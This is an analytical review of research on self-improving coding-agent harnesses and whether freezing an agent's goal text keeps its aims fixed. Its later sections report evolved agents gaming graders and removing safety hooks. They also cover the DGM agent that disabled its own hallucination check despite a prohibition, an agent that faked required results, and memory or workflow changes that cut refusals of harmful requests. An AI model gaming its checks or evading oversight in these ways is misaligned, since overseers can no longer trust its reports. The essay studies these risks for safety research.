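The loops gained most where the hand-built harness far outperformed the seed, and little or nothing elsewhere. C++ is the only case where the evolved harness far outperformed the hand-built one, and its rule against editing test files helped there because of a quirk in the grader. In TRIAGE, the evolved harness matched or beat mini-SWE-agent in 14 of 24 combinations of language and model.

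### What the proposer is asked to find

OpenAI's o1 proposes features for the DGM, and its instructions lean towards code. It is told to consider "what feature or tool could be added or improved", and the example given of a general improvement is "better or new tools usable across any repository". It is also told that the agent is already very good at choosing the right tool at the right time, and that only complex or niche tools may need explicit instructions in the prompt. In the version for Polyglot, o1 is asked whether to improve a tool or edit the workflow. The workflow code can contain prompts, so o1 could suggest a change of wording. But a model that follows these instructions will mostly propose tools and control code, even when one sentence of advice would have prevented the failure.

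o1's instructions also include the benchmark's private tests for the failed task and their results. The coding agent never sees these tests while it attempts a task. The proposer could write answers into the harness, so Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand. They report no sign of memorisation or overfitting to particular tests.

That check would catch a hard-coded answer but could miss an edit that suits how the grader works across tasks. For example, TRIAGE's rule against touching test files names no task and contains no answer, but much of its value comes from how the grader works. The SWE-bench agent's gain on Polyglot is better evidence that the DGM's edits are useful elsewhere, because the private SWE-bench tests could not have supplied answers to Polyglot's exercises.

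TRIAGE steers its proposer towards text. Yang and colleagues give it a table that matches each kind of failure to a part of the harness:

| Main sign of failure | Where the table points |
|---|---|
| Ran out of steps, money or time | Memory lessons about brevity, and a shorter context |
| Badly formatted command | The message that reports format errors |
| Stuck in a loop, or missing information | The template that presents command output |
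| Behaviour that prompting can't change | The agent's code |
| Wrong fix, broken tests or poor checking | A rule in a template or a hook |
| Missing guidance | The task template or system prompt |

The table is advisory, and the proposer may write a tool if it thinks one would help. But none of the six rows lists a tool as the remedy, and only one lists code first, so a loop with these instructions was unlikely to produce a new file editor.

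Two further rules limit what TRIAGE can find. One bans hard verification gates, so the harness may encourage the agent to run a test but may not block submission until the test passes. Yang and colleagues explain that an agent unable to meet such a condition would never finish. The DGM's patch check avoids that problem by giving up after three attempts. TRIAGE therefore excludes a kind of control code that can work, and its results can't show whether advising the agent to run a test is better than requiring it.

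The other rule lets the proposer edit at most two components per round. In three rounds it can make no more than six component edits, and in C++ it used both of its first-round edits on text. An improvement that needed a new tool, a hook and a line in the template would take two rounds, and the loop might reject the incomplete version after the first. The proposer must also turn to another component if recent rounds have changed only the task template without a confirmed gain. This requirement could add variety to the finished harness even if changing the other components helped little.

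Counts of edits by type therefore partly reflect the proposer's instructions. If most surviving edits are tools in one system and text in another, their proposers' instructions may explain the difference. A direct test would run the same loop twice from the same seed, changing only those instructions. The DGM's published comparisons vary how the search chooses parents and which agent writes the edits, but not what o1 is asked to suggest.

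### A lightly steered proposer

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives its proposer far fewer instructions. The proposer, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, receives a short guide to where to write new harnesses, how to inspect old ones and which files it may change. It can search the code, scores and full logs of every earlier candidate, and it decides whether to make a small edit or rewrite the whole program. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026.

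Their results can't settle the dispute between tools and text, because each harness is a single Python file that mixes prompts, retrieval, memory and control logic. In one experiment, a model had to sort legal cases, medical symptoms and chemical reactions into categories after seeing labelled examples. The best harness averaged 48.6% accuracy, against 40.9% for ACE, the playbook method that AHE also used as a comparison, and it added less than a quarter as much text to the model's context. The model had no files to edit in this task, so a better editing tool could not have helped. The gain came from code that decides what text the model reads, so it could be counted under either tools or text.

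Lee and colleagues also tested how much the proposer's evidence matters. When the proposer could see only the code and scores of earlier harnesses, the median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy. Written summaries of what had happened raised this to 34.9%, while full logs raised it to 50.0%. Detailed records may also matter in coding loops. Without the grader's records, TRIAGE might have spent its three rounds on something other than test-file collisions.

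### The same harness with different models

Zhang and colleagues ran their seed and evolved agents with models that had not attempted tasks during the search. In the table, the first row for each benchmark is for the model used in the search.

| Benchmark and model | Seed | Evolved agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
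| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

On SWE-bench, the three models' scores differed by at most 4 points with the seed agent and by up to 26.5 points with the evolved agent. The seed seems to have held all three back, and the two Claude models could make much better use of the improved harness than the third model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more than the model for which the search had developed the harness, so the edits clearly did more than work around one model's particular weaknesses.

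On Polyglot, the pattern is reversed. The starting agent held back only o3-mini, and the evolved agent brought it close to the other two models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models here too, but the two Claude models gained about three tasks each, with standard errors of more than 4 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wrote the edits in this run but gained almost nothing from them when it attempted the tasks itself.

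The benchmark may explain part of the contrast. Most Polyglot tasks require a solution written from scratch in one file, so an editor that overwrites whole files is much less of a handicap. The evolved agent's extra attempts and test feedback apparently added little for Claude, though they should have helped it too. Perhaps o3-mini often made an avoidable mistake that Claude did not, in which case the gain depended on how the model tended to behave, much as TRIAGE's did.

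Transfer between the benchmarks is also uneven. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as good as the 30.7% of the agent evolved there. The Polyglot agent solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the seed solved 20.0%, a difference about as large as its standard error. The tools view does not easily explain this, because the Polyglot agent had also gained string replacement, line ranges and a retry loop, yet these recovered only a small part of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench. Its retry code may have suited short exercises better than large repositories, or its editor may have had faults like those that held back agent 6. In either case, knowing which features an agent has is not enough to predict its score well.

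AHE's harness transferred more evenly. Lin and colleagues evolved it with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning, then ran it unchanged on Terminal-Bench 2 with three other models. The score rose from 51.7% to 61.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 56.2% to 62.5% with Qwen-3.6-Plus, and from 36.5% to 41.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview. GPT-5.4 gained 2.3 points at both medium and extra-high reasoning, compared with 7.3 at high reasoning, the setting used for the search.

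Each of these gains has a standard error of about 5 points, even with two attempts per task. All five were positive, which would happen about one time in 32 if the harness made no difference. This is decent evidence that the harness isn't tied to one model. But every run used the 89 tasks on which the harness had evolved, so the results don't show whether it helps on other tasks.

Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models gain more because stronger ones can work out the same routines for themselves. The order of the gains doesn't fit this very well, since Gemini had the lowest starting score but gained less than DeepSeek or Qwen. Time limits may also hide part of the harness's benefit at extra-high reasoning. AHE's step and time limits were set for GPT-5.4 at high reasoning, and at extra-high more attempts ran out of time and counted as failures.

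How much GPT-5-mini gains depends on the rest of the setup. TRIAGE gained almost nothing with it in any language, including Python, while HGM raised its score on Python tasks by 16.7 points from one seed and by 8.2 from another. Besides using different seeds, the loops used different models to write the edits. GPT-5-mini wrote its own in TRIAGE, and the stronger GPT-5 wrote them in HGM. So TRIAGE's null result doesn't mean that GPT-5-mini can't benefit from a better harness. TRIAGE's seed, with only a shell, had already solved 67.9% of the Python tasks, so it may have had few of the faults that HGM repaired.

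### Whether recent models still need more than a shell

The DGM's evidence that better editing tools help comes from models released by early 2025. Several later results suggest that a stronger model can do much of the same work through a shell. AHE's seed agent, whose only tool was a shell, scored 69.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. Lin and colleagues list scores for three human-designed harnesses: 47.2% for OpenCode, 62.9% for Terminus-2 and 71.9% for Codex. If all of these ran on the same model, the extra machinery in the human-designed harnesses helped little or lowered the score. Adding only AHE's evolved tools to its seed raised the score by 3.3 points, which could be chance.

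Fan and colleagues' results with a hand-built harness are more mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, file tools helped the smallest Nemotron model and slightly hurt the largest, which fits the idea that stronger models need such tools less. But the tools helped Mistral-Medium-3.5 the most, so neither a model's size nor its release date reliably predicts whether a shell will be enough.

A harness can also help a recent model without adding editing tools. Lee and colleagues' search found a harness for TerminalBench-2 that outperformed every other reported harness for Claude Haiku 4.5, including hand-built ones. On olympiad-level math problems, which models answered with the help of retrieved material, a single harness raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search.

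The transfer of HGM's agent to GPT-5 is weaker evidence of a gain. On all 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, the agent solved 57%, against 56.7% for the best SWE-agent entry on the leaderboard. On the 207 tasks outside SWE-bench Verified, it solved 47.8% and SWE-agent solved 48.3%. Each gap is one task. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign that the evolved design carries over to a larger model, but they did not report the seed's score with GPT-5, so the high score could come mostly from the model. Running the original seed with GPT-5 would show how much the evolved harness still adds.

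## What freezing the goal statement would give up

How much a freeze would give up depends on how much text it covers, which can range from only the sentences that state the agent's aim to every word the harness shows the model.

A *goal freeze* bars the agent from editing text that states what it must achieve or must not do, but lets it edit other lines in the same prompt. A *prompt freeze* covers the whole system prompt and the task template, but the agent can still edit memory lessons, tool descriptions and hook messages. A *text freeze* covers those as well as the fixed wording of error messages. It doesn't cover file contents or test output, which the agent needs to work.

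The table applies these freezes to eight edits from the DGM, AHE and TRIAGE. "Code only" means the agent may change the code but not the wording the code shows to the model.

| Edit | Measured change | Goal freeze | Prompt freeze | Text freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String replacement (DGM) | Not measured alone | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Patch check with retries (DGM) | Not measured alone | Allowed | Code only | Code only |
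| Rule against editing test files, with other lessons (TRIAGE, C++) | 10% → 62.5% on the evolution tasks | Allowed | In memory only | Blocked |
| Hook with a reminder to build and test (TRIAGE, C++) | +10 points, possibly chance | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Ten guidelines in memory (TRIAGE) | about +9 to +23 points | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Twelve memory lessons (AHE) | +5.6 points | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
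| Working rules in the system prompt (AHE) | −2.3 points | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Shell tool with a guard against deletion (AHE) | +3.3 points | Allowed | Allowed | Code only |

Freezing the goal statement would block none of the eight, if the rule about test files counts as a procedure. AHE would lose nothing from freezing the prompt if its swap-in test is a fair guide, because the evolved prompt alone lowered the score. But that test may understate how much the prompt helps when the other parts are in place.

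The text freeze gives up much more. It blocks nearly everything that TRIAGE's loop wrote, and even string replacement, because the model can't call a command that isn't in the tool description. The agent could rewrite the code behind the editor, but the description would still offer the overwrite command that the DGM's edit removed. Any other new tool would have the same problem. The changes that remain possible are mostly to control code that works without giving the model new text, such as retries, time limits and choosing a patch by its test score.

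A prompt freeze can also block new tools by accident. Yang and colleagues store each tool as a record with a name, a description, an example and the code, and their harness prints the tools into a section of the system prompt. The agent therefore can't add a tool if the freeze applies to the finished prompt, but it can if the freeze applies only to the file that holds the prompt's own text.

### Why benchmarks could hardly reward a new goal

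Freezing the goal appears to give up nothing, partly because of how these experiments work. Each benchmark task comes with its own goal and a grader that tests for it. The grader still tests for that goal if a loop gives the agent a different one, so a rewritten goal can raise the score only by stating the original more clearly or by describing the tests better than the task does.

A goal that users would prefer might therefore bring no measured gain. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, so "write a patch that the maintainers would merge" might be a better goal than "fix the issue". A loop that selects on the benchmark score would keep that change only if it also helped patches pass the hidden tests. The DGM, AHE and TRIAGE show that large gains are possible without goal edits, but their results don't rule out that goal edits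 could be valuable.

None of the comparisons reported for these three systems changes only the goal statement. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which is about knowing when to stop. Its agents use a set of tools to work with databases, and their tasks come in pairs. Both tasks in a pair make the same request, but in one the researchers have altered the data or the tools so that nobody can complete it. A good agent finishes the possible task and declines the impossible one.

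Luo and colleagues tested several harnesses with GPT-5.6-Luna on 60 new pairs, including the base harness with a fixed written instruction about abstaining:

| Harness | Impossible tasks declined | Possible tasks completed | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| Base with a written instruction | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Evolved | 83.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |

An instruction about when not to act is similar to goal text. With it, the agent declined four more impossible tasks and completed three fewer possible ones. Each difference has a standard error of almost 9 points, so the instruction may have had no effect on either. People also wrote the instruction in advance, so the result doesn't show what a self-editing agent would do with its goal statement.

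The evolved harness did much better. Its gain in declined tasks was nearly 22 points, with a standard error of about 8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same harness also raised that score for each of 19 other models. Luo and colleagues describe how the loop first added a check for whether missing evidence can be recovered or is a reason to stop. Later it added checks on whether the agent has authorization and whether its combined actions would breach a privacy limit.

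Some of these additions concern what the agent must not do, so a strict goal freeze might block them. Losing them would be a real loss, and it appears in a study whose grader scores restraint as well as success. But Luo and colleagues don't report how much each addition contributed, or how much of the gain came from text.

A direct test would use tasks whose stated goal omits something the user wants, such as support for an older version of a library, and a grader that checks for the omitted requirement. In some runs the agent could edit only the goal statement, and in others it could edit everything else. With a solve rate near 50%, each group would need about 800 attempts, all on separate tasks, for a 5-point difference to equal two standard errors. That is more attempts than most of these studies used, but still feasible.

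### Freezes already in use

All three systems in the next table already make some things off limits to the agent, but none locks only the agent's goal text.

| System | Fixed | Open to edits |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | The archive and the choice of parent | The agent's own code, including prompts |
| AHE | The grader, the run logs, the tracer that records each attempt, and the model settings | Prompts, tools, middleware, skills, sub-agents and long-term memory |
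| HERA | Task specifications, scoring rules, data splits, budgets, and the tools that act on the environment | Prompts, memory, internal tools, skills, control logic and sub-agents |

AHE's partial freeze on its seed prompt bars the proposer from deleting three rules of behaviour, whether they state aims or methods, but lets it add rules after them. A new rule could qualify an old one, so someone who wanted to protect an aim would have to check the additions too.

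Lin and colleagues also list their limits as prohibitions in the proposer's own prompt. One bars changes to the model's settings, on the practical grounds that such changes "consistently cause broad, hard-to-diagnose regressions". A written prohibition works only if the proposer obeys it, so file permissions would be a better basis for a freeze meant as a safeguard. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their system lacks a complete set of safeguards and call it a controlled research prototype.

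HERA comes closest to a goal freeze, because its loop can't change the task specifications or the scoring rules. But it also freezes the tools that act on the environment, which the usual proposal would let the agent edit. If the agent could rewrite those tools, it might make an impossible task possible, which would change the correct answer. The agent can edit only internal tools that process information it already has. For a coding agent, a similar rule would allow edits to a tool that summarises test output but not to one that pushes code to a live server.

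Zhang and colleagues fixed the DGM's archive and its method of choosing parents, a restriction that has little to do with goals. They list making both editable as future work, but in their discussion of safety they suggest building an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

The effect of freezing a goal statement in the DGM also depends on which statement is frozen. When the agent works on a benchmark task, its problem statement comes from the benchmark. When it edits itself, the statement comes from another model's proposal for a new feature, so it changes in every iteration. The loop loses nothing if the benchmark's statements are frozen, but freezing the self-editing statement would stop the search.

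### Rules that move from text to code

Freezing one part of the harness may just move the same content to another part, most easily from the prompt to memory. TRIAGE's memory has room for 4,800 characters, which is plenty for a list of working habits. In the languages where the rule about test files matters, it is already the first entry in the memories that Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek wrote.

The ten guidelines give a rough estimate of how much of the gain would remain under a prompt freeze. Stored only in memory, they raised DeepSeek's score by an average of about 18 points across the five languages with published figures, while the full evolved harnesses raised it by about 23. Under a real prompt freeze, the memory could also include each language's build and test commands, which the guidelines leave out, so the loss might be smaller than this 5-point gap.

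Rules can also be written as code. The DGM and TRIAGE both had to handle patches that change test files. TRIAGE's loop wrote a rule prohibiting such changes, while the DGM's agent wrote a function that rejects patches that change only test files. The function still accepts a patch that fixes the source and also adds a test, which is the kind that kept failing in TRIAGE's C++ run. A function that removed every test change before submission would come closer to the written rule, and it would work even if the model ignored that rule. If it recovered most of the C++ gain, freezing the text would give up far less than it appears to in the table, but Yang and colleagues don't report trying such a function.

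AHE's loop made this kind of move even though no freeze forced it to. One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model with a named sampling program and save two averages. The agent estimated the averages by another method, saved those numbers, then started the required program in the background and stopped it before it finished. The grader reran the program and got values around 10¹⁹ instead of the expected values of about 3 and 16. Since the second round, the system prompt had included an instruction to work from the task's exact requirements, but the agent thought its own method met them.

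In the sixth round, the loop added its hook for risky patterns, such as replacing the check named in the task with a home-made one. It also extended the shell tool's guard to cover scripts used in a final check. Both attempts then passed in that round and in the four later rounds. A prompt freeze would have allowed both edits.

The proposer's instructions encourage such moves. If a type of failure persists for two or more rounds despite fixes to one part of the harness, the proposer is supposed to undo the change and try a different part. It would therefore probably respond to a locked prompt by writing hooks.

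Some advice is hard to turn into code. Code can detect an edit to a test file or a command that deletes a result, but it can't easily determine whether a patch is as small as it should be, or whether the agent has guessed a pattern from too few examples. A hook could call a model to judge these cases. AHE's proposer is told that hooks may make their own model calls, including to "generate dynamic guidance". If a hook generated the advice this way, the advice would be written anew during each task, and a reviewer comparing two versions of the harness would not see it.

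Some instructions are already in code files. *Self-Harness* (2026) shows an edit to a Python function that returns text telling the agent to "choose the smallest remaining implementation step, then run one targeted verification". Freezing only the prompt files would leave that instruction editable.

These moves weaken one of the main arguments for freezing text, that people can easily see what has changed. A prohibition that anyone could read in a prompt is much easier to overlook as a filter on file paths inside a shell tool of more than a thousand lines. A prompt freeze could therefore leave the agent's behavior much the same while making its rules harder to review.

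### Sentences that mix aim and method

Freezing the goal would block none of the gains in the table, but only because the sentence "never modify test files" isn't counted as part of the goal. If it were, TRIAGE's loop could not have added that rule, and the freeze would have blocked the largest gain in the table.

Several of AHE's rules are just as hard to classify as method or goal. One is that "Tests and verifier scripts are the source of truth". On the database task, it worked as a method, because it made the agent go back and read the requirements properly. But it also determines what the agent should do when the tests and the user's request disagree, which is part of the goal. Under another rule, once a final check has passed, the agent must deliver the resulting files and running services without resetting them to look clean. This fixed several failures on the benchmark, but a user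 who had asked for a tidy repository would see it as a change to the request.

Asking whether the user would want a line obeyed even at the cost of a lower score doesn't always settle whether the line is a goal or a procedure. No user wants an agent to follow a faulty test, so the line about the source of truth would count as a procedure. But that line can still change what the agent treats as success, so the agent's aim can shift while the goal statement stays the same.

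HERA's checks on authorization and privacy pose a different difficulty for a goal freeze, because they add prohibitions that most people who favour a freeze would probably welcome. A rule could let the agent add limits but not remove any, much like the layered design in which lower goals may narrow higher ones. The agent could still become less useful by declining too much. HERA's selection guards against this by rejecting any new harness that gets fewer pairs right, since a pair counts only if the agent also completes the possible task.

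Someone also has to sort aims from methods. AHE's proposer already records which part of the harness each edit changes and why it chose that part, and it could also label each new sentence as an aim or a method. But if the loop rejects everything labelled as an aim and keeps whatever raises the score, the surviving sentences will include aims that the proposer labelled as methods. A separate reader would be safer. After ten rounds, AHE's system prompt was 79 lines long and its memory held 12 lessons. One person could check both in an afternoon, which is less time than the shell tool alone would take.

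## Whether an agent's aims stay fixed when only its tools can change

Anyone who freezes the goal statement but leaves the tools open is assuming that tools affect only how well an agent works. This assumption is reasonable because the language model reads the goal and decides what to do, and self-editing doesn't change its parameters. A new file editor is code, so a person can read it, test it, and restore the old version if it does harm. Ren and colleagues note that harness edits are typically faster and easier to reverse than updates to the model. The DGM's archive lets anyone trace an agent back to the seed, edit by edit.

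The DGM's record is also fairly reassuring. Zhang and colleagues monitored its agents' scores and code changes and found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. They say the changes mainly improved the agents' coding ability.

That finding is narrower than it seems, because the agents worked in sandboxes on programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues don't report comparing how often the seed and the winner refused the same harmful requests. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the general point in a heading, "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence". Zhang and colleagues warn that a self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next if the benchmark leaves out a property that people care about.

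Restoring an old version also has limits. It brings back the old tool, but it doesn't recover files the new tool deleted or remove lessons the agent saved to memory while the new tool was in use.

### Code that decides when a task is finished

In the DGM's seed agent, the model decided when a result was acceptable and the agent could stop. In the final agent, code makes that decision by rejecting some patches and picking the one with the highest test score from the rest. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug without changing the public interface, and no test covers the interface. One patch leaves the interface alone and passes 40 of 41 tests, while another changes it and passes all 41. The code picks the second patch, so the agent delivers a patch that violates the goal statement, even though the statement is unchanged and the model wrote a patch that obeyed it.

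*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how harness changes affect safety, one part of the agent at a time. In the experiment on control code, a search method called AFlow started with a workflow whose only step was to generate an answer, and revised it 20 times to raise scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct throughout. Shao and colleagues then tested the original and final workflows on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code.

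In the memory experiment, SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and wrote strategies based on its attempts. It then received the same harmful requests with those strategies in its context. The last column of the table shows the effect of a short written warning that Shao and colleagues added afterwards.

| Part that changed | Result on harmful requests | Before | After | With a caution |
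|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The percentages are all consistent with a test of 160 requests. If the test was that size, each change has a standard error of at most 5.6 points, so chance can't explain either drop in refusals.

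The final workflow looks harmless. It generates three answers independently, and a further step combines them into one. But if that step always prefers an answer to a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do. With a refusal rate of 36.3% per attempt and independent attempts, that happens with probability

0.363³ = 0.048

or about 5% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. The whole drop could therefore have occurred without the model becoming any more willing to help in a single attempt. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to refuse the same requests each time, and that would leave more refusals than the formula predicts. Something else may have contributed, such as new wording in the workflow's prompts. Shao and colleagues did find the combining step choosing the more harmful option. In one case, it preferred code that really communicated with an attacker's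 server to a simulation that only printed text.

A defender of the split can reply that the rule should treat code of this kind as part of the goal. A person would then have to approve any edit that changes how the harness accepts, rejects or ranks results. This seems right, but the freeze would then cover considerably more. Three of the six edits behind the DGM's best agent would need approval: the patch check, the choice among three candidates, and the change to selecting by test score.

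A written instruction to pay attention to safety is a weaker remedy. When Shao and colleagues added one to the combining step, the refusal rate regained 7.5 of the about 31 points it had lost. The rate of harmful code fell by 5.6 points, which could be due to chance.

### Text that reaches the model from outside the prompt

Locking the prompt file protects only some of the text that affects how the model interprets its task. The DGM's retry note contains an instruction to change the main source code, and AHE's shell displays hints about what the task requires.

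The interpretation can be wrong. If a user asks the DGM's final agent to add a missing test and change nothing else, a correct patch changes only test files. The patch check rejects that patch, and the note then directs the model to the source code. The goal statement still specifies a test, but everything the model reads after its first attempt leads it away from that task.

Shao and colleagues' memory experiment suggests how strongly such text can influence an agent. The strategies in memory came from ordinary bug fixing, yet with them in context, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45 percentage points. The rate at which it wrote harmful code that met the request rose by less than half as much. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules recovered 12.5 of the 45 points. If the agent could change only its tools, these strategies would stay out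 of its memory, but a tool could print the same sentences. Shao and colleagues did not test whether the model would follow them as readily in a tool's output.

In another test from the same study, seven models received past experiences, each with the feedback it had earned, and then a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models with these memories, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose an action that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. None of the seven did so without the memories. In a longer simulation of customer service, the agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60, then got much worse shortly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each measurement used only 10 test requests, so the timing is approximate.

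*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces how unsafe advice produced in one task affects a later one. In its opening example, a user asks a coding agent to write a Git hook (a script that Git runs automatically) that sends local environment files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard hooks in a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows the skill it saved and writes a hook that sends the files out. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

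The experiment covered 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method, all on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent worked through 18 tasks, then three harmless ones in a new session that kept only its saved skills. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. This test is harsher than an ordinary self-editing run because half of the 18 tasks were deliberately malicious. The results show that a skill library can carry harm into later sessions, but not how often that happens in normal use.

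Two earlier studies also examine how memory affects safety. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) builds household agents' memory only from harmless tasks, then tests the agents on harmful instructions. *MemEvoBench* (2026) removes an agent's evolved memory and reports that attacks then succeed much less often. This is some evidence for the split, since deleting the text undoes much of the harm.

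Agents can also filter text before it reaches the model. Mao and colleagues add one check when the agent writes a skill and another when a later task retrieves it. The first check can delete or narrow an unsafe passage but never adds anything, and the second ranks skills by usefulness minus risk. With one agent, OpenClaw, these checks cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. They also removed some steps that later tasks needed, so a second version protects useful steps more. It reduced harm by 16 points and kept the agent's usefulness within 1.3 points of its unfiltered level.

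### Tools that work but are unsafe

A new tool can make an agent less safe without changing the agent's goals. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In the first task of each pair, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, the agent could write a tool and save it. In the second, a careless tool could do damage. For example, a malicious archive might contain a path that leads outside the folder.

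Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In 34.5% of all second tasks the saved tool was flawed, and in the other 31% the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Shao and colleagues give no figure for agents that write fresh code each time, so the result doesn't show how much of the danger comes from saving tools. A model that writes insecure code will do so with or without a tool library, although a saved tool repeats the mistake each time the agent reuses it.

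Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. Shao and colleagues created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects, then asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of them. When explicitly told to check the project's safety first, it refused 69.0%.

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the split directly, because it compares loops that are allowed to edit different parts of a harness. It uses the benchmark SecRepoBench, which scores whether code works and whether it resists a known attack. The table gives the share of 60 held-out tasks on which the code did both.

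| What the loop could edit | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the seed) | 43.3% |
| The whole harness, rewritten as one block | 35.0% |
| Tools only | 40.0% |
| Skills and logic only | 48.3% |
| Tools, skills and logic, edited as separate parts | 58.3% |

"Logic" here includes the system prompt. The loop that edited only tools scored two tasks lower than the seed, which is well within sampling error. Nothing in the table suggests that confining edits to tools makes an agent's code more secure. But these scores measure the quality of the code, so they can't show whether the agent's aims changed.

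### Edits that suit the grader

A loop that keeps any change that raises the score selects tools the same way it selects prompts. Suppose a hook asks for confirmation before the agent deletes a file, and on 2 of 89 tasks the delay makes the agent run out of time. Removing the hook would raise the score by about 2 points, and the grader would not deduct anything for the lost safeguard. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes this loss of safety tools under selection as one way tool libraries become dangerous. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that the agent in its own system may similarly remove safety restrictions written into the harness.

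Edits can also tailor an agent to the grader without changing its goal text, as TRIAGE's rule about test files did. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 spent four rounds improving a research agent's preamble, a few standing rules and a thin layer of hooks. One of the finished harness's three main interventions was to "identify what the verifier actually rewards". This helps if the verifier, the program that scores the work, rewards what the user wants. Otherwise, the agent works towards the score rather than the request. The harness gave no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task.

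*CoHARL* (2026) describes a search in which the proposer could edit harness code while the model stayed fixed. The proposer made six proposals over six rounds, and a gate rejected all of them for trying to restore access to hidden tests. In the main run, an inspection of the five harnesses that passed the gate found no such access. *CoHARL* cautions that the six rejections are not an estimate of how often this would happen in general.

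Yu and colleagues' experiments support the usual safeguard, which is to stop the agent from editing its grader, but they also show that it isn't enough. When they deliberately removed this protection, the agent changed the grader and scored 100% on every measure. With the protection in place, a different search still reached 100% for both function and security on its own 30 tasks by fitting its edits to the grader, although the code it wrote was not secure. In that search, the proposer could read the grader's raw error output, and the loop accepted any new version whose rate of working code did not fall.

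Testing on tasks that the search never uses is a better check. Yu and colleagues ran a DGM-style search that rewarded function and security together. Security rose by 20 points on the search tasks but not at all on unseen kinds of bug. The reason was visible in the edited harnesses, one of which treated every bug as the same kind of memory error. To keep the held-out test from influencing the search, *Evo-Bench* (2026) freezes the chosen harness before the test and returns none of the results to the proposer.

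Selection can also improve safety when the score measures it. Yu and colleagues' full method keeps security as a separate objective. On unseen kinds of bug, it raised the share of code that both worked and was secure from 36.7% to 66.7%. *SafeEvolve* (2026) evolved a harness for safety with the model fixed, and the agent's score for harmful behaviour on the AgentHarm benchmark fell from 56.45 to 16.80. Harness edits therefore don't necessarily make agents less safe, but both results came from loops that measured safety, and the DGM, AHE and TRIAGE did not measure it.

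### The DGM's hallucination run

Zhang and colleagues tried using the DGM to repair a safety-related fault in which the model sometimes reported running a tool, with invented results, when it had run nothing. These false reports stayed in its context, so it could later treat its code as having passed tests that were never run.

The search ran for 150 iterations and scored each agent on how well it avoided the fault, with a maximum of 2. One agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67. Another scored 2.0 after only two edits but still had the fault. One of its edits had stopped the measure from detecting the fault, although its instructions prohibited changing that part of the code.

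The case is worrying for anyone relying on a freeze because an edit to ordinary harness code defeated both the stated objective, which never changed, and a written prohibition. It doesn't show that the agent intended to cheat, since the edit may have begun as a routine reorganisation of the code that happened to raise the score.

Zhang and colleagues call this "objective hacking" and connect it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they report that such hacking happened more often when the agent could see the code. Sakana AI's public account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, adds that the record of every edit let the researchers catch the problem quickly, but that more work is needed to prevent such attempts.

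This partly supports the case for the split, because reviewing the code worked. But the researchers were studying one known fault, and reviewers are likely to check a perfect score reached after two edits. They would be much less likely to check an edit that raised a coding score by three points in the same way.

### Changed behaviour and changed goals

None of these results shows that an agent acquired a new goal in the strong sense of an end it pursues by whatever means are available. The workflow may refuse less often because one of its steps picks answers over refusals. The unsafe tools show a lack of care or skill. In the hallucination run, the search rewarded an edit that made the score misleadingly good, and nobody tested what the resulting agent would do in other settings.

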